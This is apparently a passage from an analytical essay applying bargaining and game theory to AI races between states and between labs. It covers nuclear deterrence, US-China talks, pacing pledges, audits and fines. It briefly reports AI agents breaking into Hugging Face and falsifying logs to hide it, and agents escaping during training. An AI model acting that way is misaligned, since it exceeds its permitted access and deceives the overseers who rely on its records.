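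The arithmetic of a first strike supports his view. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently. The attacker would have only about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all. Raising the success rate to 99.9 percent would increase that chance to 74 percent, which still leaves about a one in four chance of nuclear retaliation. The attacker would also have to estimate these success rates from simulations, where one mistaken assumption could mean that many weapons survive.

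Whether nuclear weapons prevent a preventive attack depends on whether they will still deter after the shift in power. In the earlier model of two very patient states, suppose that each would win half the time today and that war would destroy half of all future benefits. B would then expect 0.25 of the benefit per period from attacking now. If a later war would be just as destructive, A could gain no more than 0.5 by force, even if it were certain to win. That leaves up to 0.5 for B, so B can wait. But if AI let A disarm B without destroying any of the benefits, A could take everything, and B would attack now to get 0.25 instead of nothing. Fearon expects something close to the first case, and Delaney fears the second.

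Fearon concludes that even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Such a state might still get its way on trade or regional disputes. Nuclear weapons therefore don't completely remove the motive for a preventive attack, but they make acting on it far more dangerous.

He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or weaken societies through subversion campaigns. Truthful AI used between governments would do little to stop such groups directly, but rival governments share an interest in stopping them. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China wanted a "protocol" on AI, partly to keep powerful models from such groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

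### What leaders believe about power

Even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, leaders may not believe him. Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do, regardless of what it can actually do. In the calculation above, suppose A has only a 5 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and an attack would cost B 10. The attack would save B only 1.5 on average. But if B believes the chance is 50 percent, it expects to save 15, so it attacks.

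Some leaders talk as if the winner of the AI race would take everything. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump told reporters on November 20 that "whoever wins SI wins," where "SI" stands for "super intelligence," his administration's term for AI. That may be more a slogan than a considered belief, but a rival has to decide how seriously to take it.

A truthful AI would be most useful against an exaggerated fear like B's. It could tell B that A's program was years from threatening B's nuclear forces, which could ease that fear if B believed it. If B instead underestimated the threat, learning the truth could lead it to attack, as in the earlier examples of shifting power.

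Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack, and truthful AI affects each differently. A state can protect its AI facilities by hardening or hiding them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example through openness or agreements to share technology. Openness can undo the protection that hiding provides. If concealment cuts B's chance of a successful attack from 60 percent to 30, attacking prevents an expected loss of only 7.5, which is less than the 10 B loses by attacking. If A then opens its program to reassure B and the chance of success returns to 60 percent, B will hold back only if it thinks the chance of abuse is below one in three.

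A state can't credibly threaten to retaliate if it can't tell who attacked it. A missile strike would be obvious, but Mueller points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could remain covert. A truthful AI with access to the attacker's records could reveal who was responsible, so the attacker would refuse to let anyone question it.

### Ambiguity, speed and dual use

Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the years before human-level AI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have come. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. If states can't distinguish defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst. Kreps blames deep uncertainty for the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, including those over Berlin,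 Korea and Cuba.

She therefore argues that rapid progress might be safer than slow progress, as long as rivals can track it using published test results, computing capacity and energy use. She also hopes that advanced AI could forecast how each side would interpret the other's actions. Governments and companies would run their own simulations but agree on common methods for testing them.

Truthful AI would help most if Kreps is right about the cause. But she acknowledges that a state that opens up may lose an advantage if its rival doesn't, so her remedy, transparency, can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. Systems that answer a rival only if the rival's system answers too, like the conditional devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, could help. Still, clearer information would not calm every rivalry, as the earlier models of close races show.

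Brundage thinks the main danger is the speed of the competition. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, talk to each other's militaries and agree on confidence-building measures. Brundage thinks that with AI the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. Kreps assumed that full human-level AI was still 15 to 30 years away, so they disagree partly about how long the ambiguous period will last.

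Brundage also describes a "flash war," in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone understands it. A hotline between leaders may be too slow. In principle, truthful systems on each side could ask and answer "Is this an attack?" in seconds. But both governments would have to decide in advance to trust those answers.

Brundage wants to address the race itself with common safety and security standards, ways to check that states follow them, and incentives to take part. He thinks the United States and China have common ground because neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. A truthful AI could report whether a laboratory met a standard, but it would not remove the advantage of moving first. If that advantage arrived within weeks, monthly reports would come too late.

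Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difficulty to the technology. Inspectors can recognize the facilities of a nuclear weapons program, but civilian and military AI often work the same way, so checking an agreement would require access to both economic and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance through verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols. Companies could benefit from joining, for example by charging governments higher prices and entering markets that would otherwise exclude them.

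Under this diagnosis, a truthful answer may be nearly useless. A system could honestly say that a model is civilian, and its owner could put the same model to military use the next day. If military AI needed distinct hardware that took six months to install, a monthly report would give a rival about five months' warning. Honesty alone could not provide this warning, because it would not slow a change of plan enough for others to see it and respond.

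### Who decides for a state

The calculations so far treat each country as one person with one set of interests, which leaves out reasons to race that have little to do with the rival. Suppose that under a mutual slowdown, companies and investors close to the government would lose 4 and everyone else in the country would gain 14, for a net gain of 10. A leader who gives those companies and investors 80 percent of the weight values the slowdown at 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 14 = −0.4, and refuses it.

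Even if a truthful AI confirmed that the slowdown would benefit the country, the leader would still refuse. The AI's answer might matter more to voters, who could put pressure on the leader. Compensation is also easier within a country than between rivals, since the government could in principle pay the companies through a law that its own courts would enforce. Frudd reports that Trump said he was open to "reasonable" AI regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value." This fits a leader who gives heavy weight to business losses, though he may also have believed that the whole country would suffer.

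Parts of a government can disagree as well. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing attributed new American restrictions on AI chips to divisions inside the US administration. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent later played down the differences he had described between his department and Commerce over chip policy. If Beijing had asked a truthful AI about American intentions that week, the best answer might have been that they depended on which department prevailed.

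Governments also do not control everything in their AI industries. Kreps notes that commercial developers lead much of the most advanced work and may follow different timetables from their governments, so a company's misstep could set off a crisis that neither government wanted. Brundage assumes for simplicity that companies will generally cooperate with their own governments, but he accepts that further kinds of crisis could be possible if they do not. If a company had not told its government that it was close to a breakthrough, the government could honestly but mistakenly deny that anyone in its country was.

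The bargaining theory is still useful despite these divisions, because what a leader privately stands to lose still determines which deals that leader will accept. But the divisions change which facts a rival needs to know, and they make a government's assurances less reliable even when the official who gives them is sincere.

### The US-China dialogue

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September. Later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date of the next round as November 27.

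On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government would learn from comparing test methods how capable the other's best secret model was, or how much the other would sacrifice to stay ahead. But the comparison might reduce honest disagreement about which capabilities are dangerous, which would make later disclosures easier to interpret.

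The incident channel comes closer to dealing with private information, but its announcement gave few details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted in September that the White House had given no starting date and it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

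Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network. Washington would call it an accident whether or not it was one, so Beijing would learn little from the claim alone. An attacker would give up surprise by warning its target, so Beijing would have more reason to believe Washington if the warning came before the victim had noticed anything. To give such a warning, the American government would have to learn of the break-in quickly and understand it correctly. According to VOA, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, they tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. A government relying on such logs could sincerely pass on a false account.

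None of the announced terms binds either country to slow down, limit its computing power or accept inspections. The new American chip restrictions came while officials were preparing the next round of talks. The arrangement also depends heavily on two people. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes that the talks take up a more demanding subject, what developers must do before they release a system.

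After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for AI always to remain under human control. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation on AI had followed by the time of the Beijing summit.

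The military understanding may hold without enforcement where both governments already want it, and neither has much reason to let a machine start a war. Lesser decisions are harder to reserve for people, because the side that makes them faster may gain an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to act faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A truthful AI could report whether an officer had approved each strike, but it would have more trouble establishing whether the officer had made the decision or only accepted the machine's recommendation.

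## Competing AI firms and promises to slow down

Companies, unlike states, have courts that can hold them to a deal. If one company breaks a contract, a judge can make it pay damages, and a government can impose the same rule on every company in the country. In the original delegation game, a company gains 1 by delegating, whatever its rival does, so a penalty of more than 1 would make both companies keep control. The commitment problem that Fearon finds between states should therefore be easier to solve between companies.

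### Why firms can't just sign a contract

Rivals that agree to slow down are also agreeing to offer customers less. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits American companies from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and good motives may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Rivals can more easily defend common safety standards than a common limit on how fast they improve their products.

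When Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026, he asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Lawyers still saw an antitrust risk in such agreements in November, when Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) published *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

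Critics doubt the motive for the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse." Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes it as a familiar way to raise rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that newcomers would struggle to pay for compliance that large companies can easily afford.

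These critics are right that a company's support for a pact doesn't prove that it fears the technology. If two companies each spend 10 on a race that leaves them level, a pact to stop would save each of them 10 even if AI were perfectly safe. But the same pact could reduce a real danger, so a profit motive doesn't show that the pact is a bad idea.

Investors push AI companies not to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a few companies racing for market share and investors' money, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The sale went ahead in November. A pact among today's leading companies would also leave out any company that started later, and a single company outside the pact can be enough to make the others abandon their restraint.

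### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gave an early account of how competition can lead each AI company to spend less on safety than all of them would prefer. It identifies five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other to cooperate (high trust), gain a lot if all of them do (shared upside), lose a lot if none do (shared downside), lose little by cooperating alone (low exposure), and gain little by exploiting a rival that cooperates (low advantage).

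In the assurance game from the race to delegate, a company holds back only if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will do the same.

| Condition that improves | Both hold back | Lone racer | Lone holdout | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Shared upside | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Low exposure | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Low advantage | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
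| Shared downside | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 33% |

Trust here means that confidence, so the other four conditions determine how much trust a company needs. If a company that races alone gets more than 3 in the first row, no amount of trust is enough.

Askell and colleagues want to correct some of the beliefs that keep companies from agreeing to slow down, such as that safety risks can be ignored or that companies' interests conflict more than they do. They also want companies to know that their rivals understand these beliefs are wrong. Truthful AI could help with both aims, but it could not help a company that correctly believes it would lose heavily by holding back alone.

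### A pledge that depended on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the best-known promises by an AI company to stop if necessary. The policy defined levels of capability and the safety measures each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to pause training temporarily if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

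On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of what it calls a voluntary framework, without the earlier pledge to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. It turned some measures, including a demanding standard for protecting its models from theft, into recommendations for the whole industry, but it did not lower any protection it already had. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

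The pledge was public, and a truthful AI could have confirmed that Anthropic's leaders meant it, so secrecy was not the obstacle. They gave it up because of what they might lose by keeping it alone, which Askell and colleagues would call high exposure. This is a commitment problem, and it fits the assurance game if Anthropic would have kept the pledge had others matched it.

People disagreed about how binding the pledge had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal account of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The policy even included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter on the same post on another forum replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. A truthful AI that had read the policy could have corrected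 him. He would then have trusted the pledge less from the start, but the pledge would have been no harder for Anthropic to drop.

The change may also make later promises less credible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI lab worthless. A company that truly wants to hold back then has a harder time convincing its rivals that it will.

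### The letter and the matching pledge

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

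According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories argue that no company or country can slow things down alone. This is a commitment problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. But the signatories' request for technical tools suggests that they also saw a need to measure and check what others were doing.

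Like the executives' statements of support in September, the letter is weak evidence of what any company would give up. It may still have helped by showing each company that many people at its rivals had the same worry. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the effort. The statement said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future," which did not commit OpenAI to anything in July.

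Amodei went further in his September essay, proposing a three-step plan that The Indian Express describes in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could report incidents and check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

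Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The first step was probably the easiest to match because it carries the least risk. A company with evaluators in its offices can keep working at full speed, so it loses little if its rivals refuse to let evaluators in. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them could make matters worse if Fudenberg and Koh are right about hidden progress.

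Embedded evaluators address the problem of private information, but companies' need to protect their secrets has already limited the evaluators' access. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz responded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories were doing good things but not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between checking and secrecy in arms control.

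Money could compromise the evaluators too. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to report something that would embarrass its client.

### An accord with no speed limit

On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

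The one-page accord asks each company to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court.

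The accord could help a board learn what its own engineers know. It does much less for rivals, because the auditor's findings go to the audited company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass and still be unable to compare their results.

The accord also sets no limit on how fast anyone may go, so a company can race as hard as it likes without breaking it. This leaves the commitment problem unaddressed. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says that governments might later turn these measures into law. Amodei wrote in November that the accord had called for industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

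### Why two companies paused

Two of the leading companies slowed down on their own, though in a simple prisoner's dilemma no company should. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had to pause its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In the fall, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that this came "at a real competitive cost."

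Anthropic announced a delay of its own the same day. It postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, or how closely they behave as intended. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. It says it will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

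Several explanations would let a company pause and still be racing.

OpenAI may have paused simply to protect itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. A company whose agents keep escaping may do better to hold back regardless of what its rivals do, as in the delegation game when each delegator harms only itself. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its delay, but self-interest could partly explain that delay too, since a thief who copied Anthropic's models could hand its lead to a competitor.

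Liability could have the same effect. Suppose another month of training would earn a company $40 million but has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of damage. If the company must pay for all the damage, the expected cost is $50 million, so it pauses. If it expects to pay for only half, the expected cost is $25 million, so it keeps training. None of the companies gave liability as a reason in their statements, but a company that ignored a recent incident would have trouble persuading a court that it had taken reasonable care.

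Reputation is another possible motive. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If so, restraint can help a company hire. Investors didn't seem to punish the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that Monday. But according to the same essay, Claude had sped up the company's work on replacing outside software, and Mynavi News reports that this news lowered the shares of several software companies. Investors may have cared more about the software work than about the delay.

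The last explanation is that Anthropic could wait without losing much. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. However, the company continued some small-scale research, and the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that it had released two new frontier models earlier in November. Customers would not have seen the delayed model for some time, so it is hard to judge how much Anthropic lost by waiting.

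Self-protection explains OpenAI's pauses fairly well, but Anthropic's delay less well. The delay is evidence against any model in which racing is always a company's best choice. It is much weaker evidence that companies will make large sacrifices for other people's safety, because Anthropic also stood to benefit from better security.

Another of Anthropic's decisions is more relevant to the commitment problem. The company is trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use that model to make its successors more capable, though it can still use it for safety research. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has accepted alone. A first trial might be short for other reasons, but the theory would predict this gap for a company that fears losing ground.

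OpenAI's account also points to a problem of hidden information. The company says it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. In November, the company proposed tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published its own models' progress on that measure.

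InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify those figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A trusted AI system that ran the same test inside each laboratory could solve the first of these problems. If the companies are in an assurance game, that might help them hold back together. OpenAI does not specify in its proposal who would enforce any limit.

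### What an audit can find and what a penalty can change

A law can bind companies that would never join a pact. In his September essay, as quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei called regulating all the leading US companies the most effective way to set the pace because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily." A law also avoids the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with each other.

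Some states have begun to provide enforcement. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including making false statements about those risks or failing to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also allows fines for false statements and failures to report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

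These laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties, but companies still decide how much to promise. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that companies will submit one document for the law and use another in practice, and that their risk reports could satisfy the rules while revealing little. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than the cost of two days of Anthropic's contract with Accenture, if the reported price is right.

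Under Amodei's proposals, government agencies, or auditors they approve, would test the most capable models, and the authorities could block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to society was unacceptable. He wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. Obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits if it had been careless.

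To see what truthful AI would add, suppose a company can gain $200 million by secretly skipping a required waiting period. The table gives the fine needed to deter it.

| Chance that an audit catches the company | Fine needed if it keeps the gain | Fine needed if regulators also block the model and remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 billion | $800 million |
| 90% | $222 million | $22 million |
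| 100% | $200 million | None |

A truthful AI could move an audit from the first row toward the last. It could tell the auditor whether the records covered every training run and whether staff followed the framework the company had given the state. It could ease the conflict over access that has limited the embedded evaluators by giving only narrow answers. And it could answer follow-up questions that a company can avoid in a carefully written risk report.

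But even with a perfect audit, a $1 million fine would not deter a company that stood to gain $200 million. The company would admit the violation, pay the fine and keep the gain. Karpf makes a similar point about Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank regulators. Bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them.

A regulator must also be willing to use its powers. Blocking a model could cost investors and customers a great deal, and the company would lobby against it. If the company expects the government to give in half the time, an audit that is certain to catch it works no better than one that catches it half the time. In this example, the regulator would need a fine of $200 million on top of the power to block the model, provided it always collected the fine when it did act.

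American law would not bind developers in China directly. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on chip exports, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.
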